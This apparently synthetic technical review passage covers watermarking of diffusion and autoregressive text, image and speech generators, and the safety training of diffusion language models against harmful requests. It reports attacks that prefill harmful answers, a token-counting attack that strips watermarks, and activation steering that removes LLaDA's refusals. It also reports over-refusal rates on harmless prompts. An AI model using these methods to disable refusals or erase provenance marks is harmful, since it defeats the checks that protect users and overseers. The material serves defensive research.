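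Simpler methods sometimes did as well. A red-green watermark tied to position reached 99.5% on LLaDA 2.1's summaries, with the same ROUGE-L as the tilted chain, but only 59.5% on LLaDA's summaries. dgMARK, which encodes its signal in the order in which positions are filled and leaves the token probabilities unchanged, reached 91.0% on LLaDA's summaries. Generation took about 8.5% longer with the block version of TIDEmark and 27% longer with the step-by-step version.

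Luxembourg and colleagues also edited LLaDA's watermarked answers to finance questions. The table shows the percentage still detected after editing, with thresholds set for 5% false positives on unedited text. The last two columns show how much the watermark lowered quality before any edits, measured by the drop in ROUGE-L and the rise in cross-entropy, another measure of how surprising the text is.

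| Method | 20% of words deleted | 20% replaced | Translated and back | Rewritten by a model | ROUGE-L lost | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DWM | 21.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 2.5% | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| dgMARK | 21.0% | 33.0% | 30.0% | 10.5% | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| DMark | 91.5% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 15.5% | 1.37 | 0.28 |
| TIDEmark, strong tilt | 74.5% | 95.5% | 62.0% | 20.5% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

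LR-DWM scored low partly because it was run at a weak setting, since its texts were hardly more surprising than unmarked ones. Raban and colleagues used a stronger bias and still detected 98.8% of texts after deleting 10% of the words, at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. TIDEmark did well on replaced words in a version that derives each block's secret state from the block's number, which fails if someone copies an excerpt. Detection after replacement fell from 95.5% to 58.5% when the state came from the previous block's text instead. Rewriting defeated every method on LLaDA, but DMark still detected 51.0% of the rewritten answers on LLaDA 2.1.

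### SynthID-Text

According to Luxembourg and colleagues, Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini, and Anthropic has announced it for future versions of Claude. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises machine-readable marking at launch for every Claude model released in the EU from 2 August 2026. SynthID-Text gives candidate tokens secret scores and runs a tournament that higher-scoring tokens tend to win. Like the red-green watermark, it derives these scores from the preceding tokens, so it would have the same problem on a diffusion language model, where some of those tokens may not have been generated yet.

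None of the studies above tested SynthID-Text on a diffusion language model, and no one appears to have published a version adapted to one. The closest evidence comes from Scott Aaronson's watermark, which also assigns secret scores to tokens based on their context. When Gloaguen and colleagues applied it to LLaDA only where the context already existed, they detected about 30 percentage points fewer texts than with their own method at a low watermark strength, for most kinds of context. Averaging over the likely contexts might also repair SynthID-Text's tournament, but someone would have to derive how it affects the scores. Google has a practical reason to work this out because it also makes a diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion.

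## Text watermarks moved to image tokens

Unlike a diffusion language model, an image model that generates one token after another always has the preceding tokens that the red-green watermark needs, so a developer can boost green tokens exactly as in text. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) did this with three image models in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*. On unedited pictures, the detector found at least 98% of the watermarks at a false-positive rate of 1%. After edits such as blur and JPEG compression, it found only 22% to 50%, depending on the model. The detector has to turn the picture back into tokens before it can count the green ones, and many tokens change in that conversion.

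### Turning a picture back into tokens

A text detector also has to recover the tokens, but this rarely goes wrong. In 1,000 answers from the language model Llama 3.1, 99.5% of the tokens came back unchanged. Errors can occur when a word can be split into tokens in more than one way. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains "cons", "istent" and "consistent", so if the model writes "consistent" as two tokens, the tokeniser will read it back as one.

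When unaltered images from Taming, an early model that generates images of ImageNet classes, were tokenized again, only 66% of the tokens matched the originals. The rate fell to 31% after strong JPEG compression and 2% after a 10-degree rotation. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) call this problem retokenization mismatch in *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models*.

Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons why the tokens recovered from a picture can differ from those that generated it. First, developers train an image tokeniser to preserve how a picture looks after conversion to tokens and back, but not to recover the same tokens from a decoded picture. A slight error in the encoder's output can then make a different codebook entry the nearest one. Second, each token corresponds loosely to one patch of the picture, so rotating or cropping the picture changes the content of nearly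 every patch.

### What the lost tokens do to the test

Suppose a picture has 256 tokens, the same quarter of the codebook is green at every position, and the watermark raises the green share to 0.55. An unmarked picture would have about 64 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.9. If the detector recovers every token, it counts about 141 green ones, for a z-score of 11.1. If it recovers only 66% of them, those are still 55% green, but the rest are green at the chance rate of 25%. The count drops to about 115 and the z-score to 7.3.

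With one token of context, the preceding token determines the green list, so both tokens must survive for the signal to remain. If tokens change independently, the share of tokens that still carry the signal is the square of the survival rate.

| Change to the picture | Tokens recovered | z, fixed list | z, one token of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| JPEG compression | 31% | 3.4 | 1.1 |
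| Blur | 26% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Added noise | 17% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 2% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Crop or mirror image | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Taming measured the survival rates, and the z-scores are calculated from the assumptions above. At the usual threshold of about 2.3, the detector would mostly find a watermark that uses a fixed list after JPEG compression, and mostly miss one whose list depends on context.

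In *CHORD*, Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern on LlamaGen. The table gives the share of watermarks detected at a 1% false-positive rate, for green lists that depend on different numbers of preceding tokens.

| Change to the picture | Tokens changed | No context | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| JPEG compression | 61% | 97.0% | 83.8% | 54.7% | 24.2% |
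| Crop by 5% | 85% | 64.7% | 32.3% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 96% | 16.0% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

These rates are higher than the illustration suggests, partly because Fu and colleagues used a boost of 8, four times that of Jovanović and colleagues. Neighbouring tokens also tend to change together, which leaves more contexts intact. The overlap between green lists before and after JPEG compression implies that all four context tokens survived about 9% of the time, compared with 2% if tokens changed independently.

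### Retraining the tokeniser

Jovanović and colleagues repaired the round trip itself. They trained the decoder D together with a copy of the encoder, E′, which only the watermark detector uses. The loss is

‖ẑ − E′(a(D(ẑ)))‖² + λ · (change in the decoder's pictures)

Here ẑ stands for the codebook vectors of the original tokens, and a is a random edit such as JPEG compression. The first term rewards recovering the vectors from the edited picture, and the second keeps the pictures close to the old decoder's. Training leaves the original encoder, the codebook and the transformer that generates the tokens unchanged. For Taming, it took two hours on 16 GPUs.

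Retraining can't undo a rotation, so the team added a synchronisation layer that uses an existing post-hoc watermark to hide a different message in each quarter of the finished picture. The detector finds the four messages, uses them to identify how the picture was turned, flipped or cropped, and reverses the change before looking for green tokens.

| Model and repair | No change | Ordinary edits | Rotation, flip, crop | Purification |
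|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taming | 99% | 26% | 1% | 43% |
| Taming, retrained | 100% | 92% | 1% | 70% |
| Taming, retrained and synchronised | 98% | 83% | 82% | 69% |
| Chameleon | 98% | 50% | 2% | 80% |
| Chameleon, retrained | 99% | 89% | 2% | 82% |
| Chameleon, retrained and synchronised | 97% | 76% | 64% | 81% |

Purification is an attack that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Chameleon resisted it fairly well even before retraining, probably because its pictures have 1,024 tokens. Quadrupling the number of tokens doubles z, all else being equal.

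The synchronisation layer lowers detection after ordinary edits, because the detector sometimes reverses a rotation that never happened. An attacker could also erase the four messages and then rotate the picture. Longer contexts make the watermark less robust, even after retraining. On Taming, detection after ordinary edits fell from 92% with one token of context to 73% with three, and detection after purification fell from 70% to 24%.

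The generator family was the same throughout. Chameleon generates both text and images with a single transformer, one token at a time, and the red-green test is the same for both. Text and images use different tokenisers, and retraining only the decoder and the detector's encoder restored most of the lost detection. Saying that a watermark "works on autoregressive models" is therefore too broad, because whether the mark survives can depend on the tokeniser.

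Because the test is the same, a detector can pool the green tokens from an article's text and its illustration. When Jovanović and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the text tokens, pooling raised detection from about 90% to 100%. But a badly damaged picture dilutes the count, and the pooled rate fell below 60% when the picture had strong noise.

Speech models have the same weakness. Moshi generates speech as tokens, but only 36% of them were recovered when its unedited audio was converted back into tokens. Retraining raised watermark detection after ordinary edits from 62% to 80%, but did not help when the audio was cut or played at a different speed.

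Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, found that the encoder was also the weak point in tracing pictures that carry no watermark. Their detector measures, among other things, how close the encoder's vectors lie to codebook entries, since a generated picture started out as exact entries. With the original encoder, it detected 6.2% of pictures from the image model RAR, at a false-positive rate of 1% on ImageNet photographs. With a retrained encoder, it detected 100%. The method has no secret key, so a real photograph passed through the tokeniser would probably look generated too, and two services with the same tokeniser would be hard to tell apart.

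### Giving similar tokens the same colour

Changed tokens usually come back as similar ones, so a token for pale sky might return as one for slightly darker sky. *ClusterMark* (Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the codebook into 64 groups of similar tokens and gives every token in a group the same colour. The previous token's group, rather than the token itself, determines which groups are green next. A token that changes to another in its group therefore keeps its colour and leaves the next token's green list unchanged.

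This needs no training, though a developer can also train a classifier to predict the groups from edited pictures. The table shows detection at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model and method | JPEG | Blur | Noise | Colour change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen, no groups | 69.2% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 57.3% | 5.90 |
| LlamaGen, ClusterMark | 95.6% | 66.3% | 36.9% | 79.2% | 6.12 |
| LlamaGen, ClusterMark with classifier | 89.3% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 95.1% | 6.12 |
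| RAR-XL, no groups | 58.6% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 53.2% | 3.14 |
| RAR-XL, ClusterMark | 90.1% | 10.0% | 8.7% | 66.1% | 3.96 |
| RAR-XL, ClusterMark with classifier | 96.4% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 94.3% | 3.96 |
| RAR-XL, retrained tokeniser | 95.4% | 65.2% | 47.6% | 71.8% | 4.23 |

The last row shows the method of Jovanović and colleagues without synchronisation. They recommend a boost of 2, while ClusterMark used 5, so the two methods may not have been equally strong. Jovanović and colleagues reported no loss of quality on RAR-XL, but Lukovnikov and colleagues used the released code and saw FID rise from 3.13 to 4.23.

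Grouping lowers image quality, because the watermark may discourage a whole range of similar tokens at once. FID rose more on RAR-XL, whose codebook has 1,024 entries, than on LlamaGen, which has 16,384. When Jovanović and colleagues tried 100 groups, the watermark became more robust but the images got noticeably worse. Rotation and cropping still defeat ClusterMark unless the developer adds a synchronisation layer.

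C-reweight, from Wu and colleagues, uses groups of tokens without changing the model's probabilities on average. A secret code, derived from the key and the preceding tokens, picks one group at random. Suppose the model gives two groups probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the code picks the first, the sampler always uses it. If the code picks the second, the sampler uses it 60% of the time and otherwise uses the first. The second group then appears in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases, which matches the model's probability. The detector counts how often a token belongs to the group that the code picked.

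On Emu3, whose images have 4,096 tokens, C-reweight reached detection rates of 96% to 99% across four sets of prompts, compared with 93% to 95% for the best older method that also preserves the probabilities. A fixed green list did about as well as C-reweight, but it distorts the probabilities. C-reweight derives its code from the exact preceding tokens, so changing a token can spoil the test for the tokens after it, even if the new token is in the same group. ClusterMark avoids this by using groups for the context too. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) applies grouping to audio tokens for the same reason.

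### Swapping tokens for near neighbours

*Training-Free Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes IndexMark, which edits an image's tokens after the model has generated them all. Beforehand, an algorithm divides the codebook into pairs of nearly identical tokens and labels one of each pair green and the other red. IndexMark replaces red tokens with their green partners, except where the model gave the red one a much higher probability. About 50% of the tokens in an unmarked image are green, compared with 100% in a fully marked one.

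The swaps hardly alter the picture. In tests by Lukovnikov and colleagues, IndexMark's FID on LlamaGen was 5.84, the best of any method. But IndexMark gives the most similar tokens opposite colours, whereas ClusterMark gives them the same colour. If 31% of tokens survived JPEG compression and the rest all came back as their partners, only 31% would be green, fewer than in an unmarked picture. In practice, a changed token can come back as any of many similar tokens, and Tong and colleagues retrain the encoder to reduce these errors. Even with that encoder, IndexMark's detection rate after blur was 17.1%, compared with 66.3% for ClusterMark without any training.

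To handle cropping, IndexMark shifts the picture through all 64 positions within an 8 by 8 pixel patch and reports a watermark if any position passes the test. If the 64 tests were independent and each had a 1% false-positive rate, IndexMark would flag 47% of unmarked pictures. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold to a z-score of about 3.6.

Lexical Bias Watermarking, introduced in *Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (Hui, Song and colleagues, 2025), also relies on fixed lists. It boosts the green tokens during generation. A second version converts a finished picture to tokens, replaces each red token with the nearest green one, and decodes the result. This version needs a tokeniser but does not depend on a particular generator.

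Boosting during generation kept detection after JPEG compression at 93% or higher on all three models tested. The models differed much more under CtrlRegen, an attack that redraws the picture with a diffusion model. The detector found 76% of the watermarks on RAR and 61% on VQ-GAN, but only 1% on VAR, the original next-scale model. Hui and colleagues had marked only VAR's largest token map, which holds mostly fine detail, and CtrlRegen replaces such detail. Against this attack, how the model divides a picture into scales does seem to matter.

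### False positives and secrecy

The binomial test assumes that a quarter of the tokens in an unmarked picture are green. Taming uses only 971 of its 16,384 codes, so a randomly drawn green list can easily contain slightly more than a quarter of the codes in use. With a fixed list, a typical deviation of 1.3 percentage points would raise a false-positive rate of 1% to about 3%. Jovanović and colleagues avoid this by choosing the green codes separately among the used and unused codes.

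Blank areas cause another kind of false positive. Lukovnikov and colleagues found that some keys counted a white token as green when it followed another white token, so unmarked pictures with large white areas looked watermarked. They tried several keys and kept the best one. Jovanović and colleagues count each combination of context and token only once, which should prevent most such errors but leaves fewer tokens to count.

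As in text, a fixed list is the easiest kind to discover, although it survives edits best. Fu and colleagues counted the tokens in 500 watermarked LlamaGen pictures and treated the most frequent quarter as green, which recovered almost the whole list. They then replaced those tokens with similar ones from outside the list. Marked pictures had almost always scored higher than unmarked ones, but after the attack they did so only 1.5% of the time. Open models have public tokenisers, so they lack the secrecy that Jovanović and colleagues had suggested might make fixed lists safe for images. Hui and colleagues instead draw each picture's list from a pool of 32, which makes the overall token counts look nearly normal.

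CHORD, Fu and colleagues' method, derives the green list from the previous token, the position, and the average of the preceding block of 32 token vectors. Similar tokens have similar vectors, so the average changes little after an edit. A small trained network turns the average into a list that also changes gradually. CHORD detected 96.5% of watermarks after JPEG compression and 68.2% after cropping, about the same as the fixed list. After the counting attack, a marked picture still outscored an unmarked one 94.3% of the time.

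The lists are less varied than this suggests. Two lists from different pictures share about 78% of their tokens, compared with 25% for random lists. Counting over whole pictures may miss this because CHORD's training only penalises overlap between positions in the same picture. An attacker who counted tokens separately at each position might learn more, but would need many more pictures.

### Random-order and masked generators

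Most of these repairs were designed for models that generate images row by row. Whether they work with other generation orders depends on what determines the green list.

| Method | What determines the green list | Needs a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained tokeniser | Either a fixed list or the previous token | Only with the previous token |
| ClusterMark | The previous token's group | Yes |
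| C-reweight | The preceding tokens | Yes |
| CHORD | The preceding block, previous token and position | Yes |
| IndexMark | Fixed pairs | No |
| Lexical Bias Watermarking | One of 32 fixed lists | No |

Hui and colleagues chose fixed lists partly because some models generate tokens in a random or unknown order. They tested this only indirectly, on RAR, which shuffles the order during training but which Lukovnikov and colleagues classify as a left-to-right model. Fixed lists also suit next-scale models, because the tokens within one map have no order. According to Fu and colleagues, *UniMark* (2026) works with both next-token and next-scale models without using context, and can hide a message of several bits.

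None of these experiments used a masked generator such as MaskGIT. MaskGIT's tokeniser works on the same principle as LlamaGen's, so the detector would probably lose many tokens too, and the same retraining should help. The closest evidence is from VQ-Diffusion, which refines a grid of discrete tokens over several steps. Zhao and colleagues' retrained encoder raised the tracing rate for its pictures from 86.1% to 100%.

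In a masked image generator, the sampler could use DMark's method of guessing missing neighbours to supply the context, but the detector would still have to recover those neighbours from the picture. A fixed list avoids both problems but is easier to discover by counting tokens. A list tied to each token's place in the grid would be harder to discover this way and would not depend on neighbours, but it would need a synchronisation layer to survive cropping.

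A boost would also affect the order in which MaskGIT fills the grid, which depends on confidence. If the program computes confidence after the boost, it will tend to keep green tokens and redraw red ones. This could strengthen the watermark but also make the model commit to parts of the picture too early. Computing confidence from the original probabilities would avoid this bias towards green tokens.

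## Refusal in diffusion language models

The order in which a model fills in its tokens affects refusals as well as watermarks. Developers usually teach a language model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with answers such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", or by rewarding it when it prefers such answers. In left-to-right models, this training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, a pattern that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues named shallow alignment in 2024. This is often enough, because every later word depends on the first few, and almost any likely continuation of "I'm sorry, but I" is a refusal.

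### When the opening need not come first

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream can write later parts of an answer before the beginning. A model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" may not have learned what to write in a later gap when the text around it is already harmful. Attacks often exploit this by supplying part of the answer in advance.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how much refusal training changes LLaDA's predictions over the course of a harmful answer. They filled in harmful answers to 150 requests token by token and, at each step, computed the KL divergence between the predictions of the refusal-trained model and those of the base model. The divergence was large in the first steps and then fell quickly, whether they filled the positions from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. In random order, the first steps are scattered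 over the whole answer, so position alone can't explain the drop. More likely, refusal training loses its influence as harmful text accumulates.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the effect of when a refusal appears from the effect of where it appears by placing a refusal phrase at one of five points in the answer before sampling began. LLaDA's base model gave harmful answers to 86% of requests without the phrase, 8% with it at the start, 35% with it halfway through and 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. For Dream's base model, the figures were 66%, 11%, 49% and 60%. A refusal present from the first step can reduce harmful answers wherever it is placed, but it reduces them far more at the start.

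These models can fill in tokens in any order, but in practice they tend to write from left to right. In *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025), LLaDA wrote 128-token answers in 32 steps, and the average position of newly filled tokens rose almost linearly with the step number. Dream and MMaDA showed the same tendency. These models therefore still write the opening words of an ordinary refusal first.

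### Training refusal beyond the opening

Xie, Song and Luo argue that the middle of an answer matters more for safety than the opening. When they inserted compliant phrases into LLaDA's answers, later insertions led to more harmful text. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on both LLaDA and Dream. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues used one kind of phrase at the start and another in the middle. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, so their test is a better guide to the effect of position.

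The training method that Xie and colleagues built on their argument, MOSA, does work well. It rewards the model for making a refusal sentence likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens:

reward = max_k log p(refusal sentence at k) − max_k log p(harmful sentence at k)

Here k is the position where the sentence starts. Taking the maximum lets the refusal appear anywhere in the window. Each refusal sentence also contains an end marker, which cuts the answer short if the opening was harmful. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took 12 minutes on two GPUs.

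MOSA reduced the average success rate of eight kinds of attack on LLaDA from 73% to 7% on one standard set of harmful requests. The same training aimed at the opening words reduced it to 30%. With MOSA, LLaDA's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell only from 69.8% to 68.3%. MOSA was weaker against requests disguised as stories or metaphors, and one such attack succeeded 14% of the time.

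The comparison between middle and opening targets isolates the effect of position unusually well, because nothing else changed. It doesn't show that diffusion caused the gain, though. Qi and colleagues had already recommended extending refusal training past the opening tokens in left-to-right models, and an end marker in the middle would also cut short a harmful answer from those models. Training an autoregressive model the same way would show how much of the gain is specific to diffusion.

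Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains a model to refuse at every position. It hides a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and trains the model to predict the end marker at each hidden position. The marker can go anywhere because it is a single token, whereas a refusal sentence needs several neighbouring positions in the right order. The hidden share varies from almost none to all of the answer, so the model also learns to stop when much of the harmful text is already there. For safe answers, including proper refusals, the model learns to predict the original tokens, as in LLaDA's normal training.

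The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five kinds.

| Further training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary refusals | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Preference for safe answers | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

Ordinary refusal training barely helped, although its examples came from the same dataset. The gap was widest for attacks that supply part of the answer. On LLaDA, these succeeded 82.9% of the time before further training, 79.6% after ordinary refusal training and 1.3% after A2D. A2D also remained effective under five different filling orders. In its worst result, one attack succeeded 22.5% of the time when LLaDA wrote strictly from left to right.

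A2D reduced ability only slightly, with maths scores falling by about one or two points. Jeung and colleagues found no wrongful refusals on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous ("how can I kill a python process"). But on 70 similar long prompts, LLaDA answered 47.1% after A2D, compared with 55.7% before. Dream answered only 14.3% even before the training. A2D's refusals are also less helpful to honest users, who get a blank or cut-off answer with no explanation.

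The system can also use the end marker to detect harmful requests, refusing at once if the marker's probability at the first hidden position exceeds 0.9 in the first step. This made refusals six times faster on a set of harmful requests and wrongly rejected 1.6% of the XSTest prompts.

### Changing which tokens the sampler keeps

A refusal can also fail because the sampler discards it. Wang and colleagues found that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top candidate at one of the first 16 positions at some point during sampling. The sampler kept such a word in only 4% of these answers. The refusal signal lasted about 7 consecutive steps in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones.

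Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, blame the usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions. Their defence adds noise to the choice:

score = (1 − α) · confidence + α · random number between 0 and 1

Suppose the candidates are "sorry" at one position, with a confidence of 0.55, and "Here" at another, with 0.70. If only one can be kept, the usual rule keeps "Here". With α = 0.3, "sorry" is kept instead if its random number is more than 0.35 higher than the one for "Here", which happens about 21% of the time. DiffuGuard shrinks α to zero during sampling, because later randomness harms the text and does little for safety.

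A second part of DiffuGuard audits the first block of the answer. It compares the model's average internal state for the full prompt with its state for the bare request, without any surrounding text:

divergence = 1 − cos(h_full, h_bare)

If the divergence is too high, DiffuGuard masks a random part of the block again and has the model refill it without reusing the earlier tokens. The audit provides most of the protection against attacks that supply part of the answer. Without it, two such attacks on LLaDA succeeded 90% and 98% of the time, compared with 60% and 52% with the full method. The noise helped slightly against ready-made adversarial prompts and lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by three points.

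Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard, combined with a safety reminder added to the prompt, lowered the average attack success rate over four models and six attacks from 47.9% to 14.7%. The rate was 27.8% with DiffuGuard alone and, going by the paper's figures, about 33% with the reminder alone.

Wang and colleagues' defence, RAEC, locks a refusal word in place if it stays likely for three consecutive early steps and outweighs words of agreement such as "sure". On direct harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, RAEC reduced unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream, with almost no change in maths scores. The gain is modest, but the method needs no training and no extra runs of the network.

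Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers. Jeung and colleagues found that an attack that supplies part of the answer succeeded against unprotected LLaDA 82% of the time, but Wang and colleagues measured only 9% with the same set of harmful requests. Differences in the judge or in answer length could explain the gap. Jeung and colleagues found that longer answers made unprotected LLaDA-1.5 easier to attack.

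### Detecting a harmful request before decoding

A masked model computes internal vectors for every position of the answer before it has written anything. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used these vectors to detect harmful requests. Their system, ReFuse, has two linear classifiers. One takes the average vector over the prompt, and the other takes the average over the still-empty answer. ReFuse refuses if a weighted average of their scores reaches a threshold:

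λ · p_prompt + (1 − λ) · p_answer ≥ τ

For example, with λ and τ both at 0.5, scores of 0.3 from the prompt and 0.9 from the empty answer combine to 0.6, so ReFuse refuses. Training the classifiers used 2,048 labelled requests and did not change the language model.

Hazimeh and colleagues tested several defences on the same nine sets of harmful requests and attacks. The last two columns of the table give the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

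| Defence | Attacks, LLaDA | Attacks, LLaDA-1.5 | Attacks, Dream | Harmless refused, LLaDA | Harmless refused, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 61.1% | 44.3% | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| DiffuGuard | 46.1% | 44.7% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 49.0% |
| Safety reminder | 28.4% | 26.6% | 13.9% | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| Prompt classifier alone | 11.3% | 12.3% | 20.3% | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| Answer classifier alone | 11.6% | 13.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
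| ReFuse | 3.3% | 4.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 33.3% |

DiffuGuard did much worse here than in its own paper. Li and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of one attack on LLaDA from 99% to 52%, but in this test the rate was 94%. DiffuGuard's audit may be the cause, because it needs the bare request, which a service has to separate from the surrounding text. Neither paper tests this explanation.

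The two classifiers catch different attacks. On LLaDA, one attack that supplies part of the answer got past the prompt classifier 63% of the time and past the answer classifier 6% of the time. A left-to-right model has no vectors for unwritten positions, so only the prompt classifier has a direct equivalent in that kind of model. On LLaDA, the prompt classifier alone stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

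On Dream, the average attack success rate with ReFuse is less than one percentage point lower than with the safety reminder, and ReFuse refuses more of the harmless XSTest prompts. It also missed 87% of attacks that nest a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task. An attacker who could see ReFuse's score and rewrite the prompt accordingly succeeded for 11% of harmful goals on LLaDA after nine rounds. Hazimeh and colleagues did not test attackers with full access to the classifiers, and such attackers would probably do better.

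### The refusal direction

Steering a language model's refusals usually starts from a difference of averages. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and compute

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

where μ is the average activation for each group. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for making a refusal more likely:

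x′ = x + α · r

In a model with only two activation values, the average activations might be (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is then (1, 0), and adding it with α = 2 turns the average harmless activation into the average harmful one.

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal in left-to-right models. Later studies, described in *Minionese* (2026), found that many directions can control refusal and that recognizing a request as harmful is partly separate from refusing it.

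Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, running the network once on each prompt without simulating sampling. The best direction had a strong effect on both LLaDA models. On 100 new harmful requests, LLaDA's refusal rate fell from 97% to between 0% and 4%, depending on where they read the direction. A direction computed from English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, and vice versa. The evidence from MMaDA is weaker because that model refused only 26% of the requests before steering. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA, so the strong results come from one family of weights.

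Shnaidman and colleagues could also extract the direction from the chat-template tokens that come before the user's instruction. This would be impossible in a left-to-right model, because the causal mask makes those tokens' activations the same for every request, so the difference between the averages is zero. LLaDA has no such mask, and the same extraction should be possible in any other model whose prompt tokens can attend to later ones.

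Intervening only in the early denoising steps of each block had a much larger effect than intervening only in the late ones, and most of the effect came from the first block. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a refusal word has the most influence when the sampler fixes it early. By contrast, the warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the first steps of an image uncorrected.

### What the LLaDA-to-Llama test can show

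Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's refusal direction to Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model. The direction had no measurable effect, and they concluded that how a model represents safety depends on its architecture.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because separately trained models share no coordinate system. A developer could rotate all of a network's internal vectors and adjust its weights to compensate without changing the outputs, but a direction read before the rotation would no longer match. Training from different random starting weights has a similar effect. If one model represents refusal along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), moving the first vector into the second model changes something unrelated. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

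One would therefore expect the null result even if both models handled refusal in exactly the same way. A useful control would be to move a direction between two autoregressive models trained separately. If that also had no effect, the difference between diffusion and autoregression could not be the explanation.

Models with a common origin are more likely to have similar internal representations. Hazimeh and colleagues moved ReFuse's classifiers between LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 without retraining them. On LLaDA, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with the classifiers from LLaDA-1.5 and 3.3% with its own. On LLaDA-1.5, the classifiers from LLaDA did slightly better than its own.

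### Diffusion models converted from autoregressive ones

A better test of the generator family's effect requires a diffusion model that began as an autoregressive one. Dream is such a model, trained from the weights of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. *Dream 7B* (2025) describes how the developers also kept Qwen2.5's method of using each position's activation to predict the next token, so that the new training would stay aligned with the old representations. Conversion can still shift those representations, and *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) points out that earlier conversions, including Dream, do not explicitly constrain the model's internal geometry to stay the same.

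The available evidence suggests that much of the internal mechanism of refusal carries over from autoregressive to diffusion language models. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, found that the neurons involved in refusal overlap substantially between Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and Dream, a diffusion model, so a map of these neurons made on Qwen2.5 is also useful on Dream.

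Whole weight updates can carry over too. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) merged the weight changes from Qwen2.5's instruction training into Dream. Dream then scored 45.8% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, compared with 38.4% for its own instruction-trained version. In the other direction, adding the changes from Dream's instruction training to the Qwen2.5 base model raised its score for following instructions from 40.5% to 46.7% but lowered its GSM8K score from 62.5% to 56.0%. These experiments did not measure refusal.

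No published study appears to have moved a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 to Dream. Dream's instruction training after its conversion from Qwen2.5 would confound such a test, because instruction training can change how a model refuses. When *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist, the diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini wrongly went along with 39% of the questions and the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0 with 80%. The diffusion model relied on a few stock phrases, and the paper leaves open whether its caution came from diffusion or from fine-tuning.

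Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, provide a way to get a more closely matched pair of models. They converted Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and two other autoregressive models into diffusion models by freezing all the original weights and training small added modules, which make up 4% to 6% of the final parameters. Each conversion took at most four hours on one GPU. A researcher could convert a model that already refuses, compute its refusal direction before and after, and apply each direction to both versions. The added modules would still alter the activations, but the two versions would share the same original weights and refusal training.

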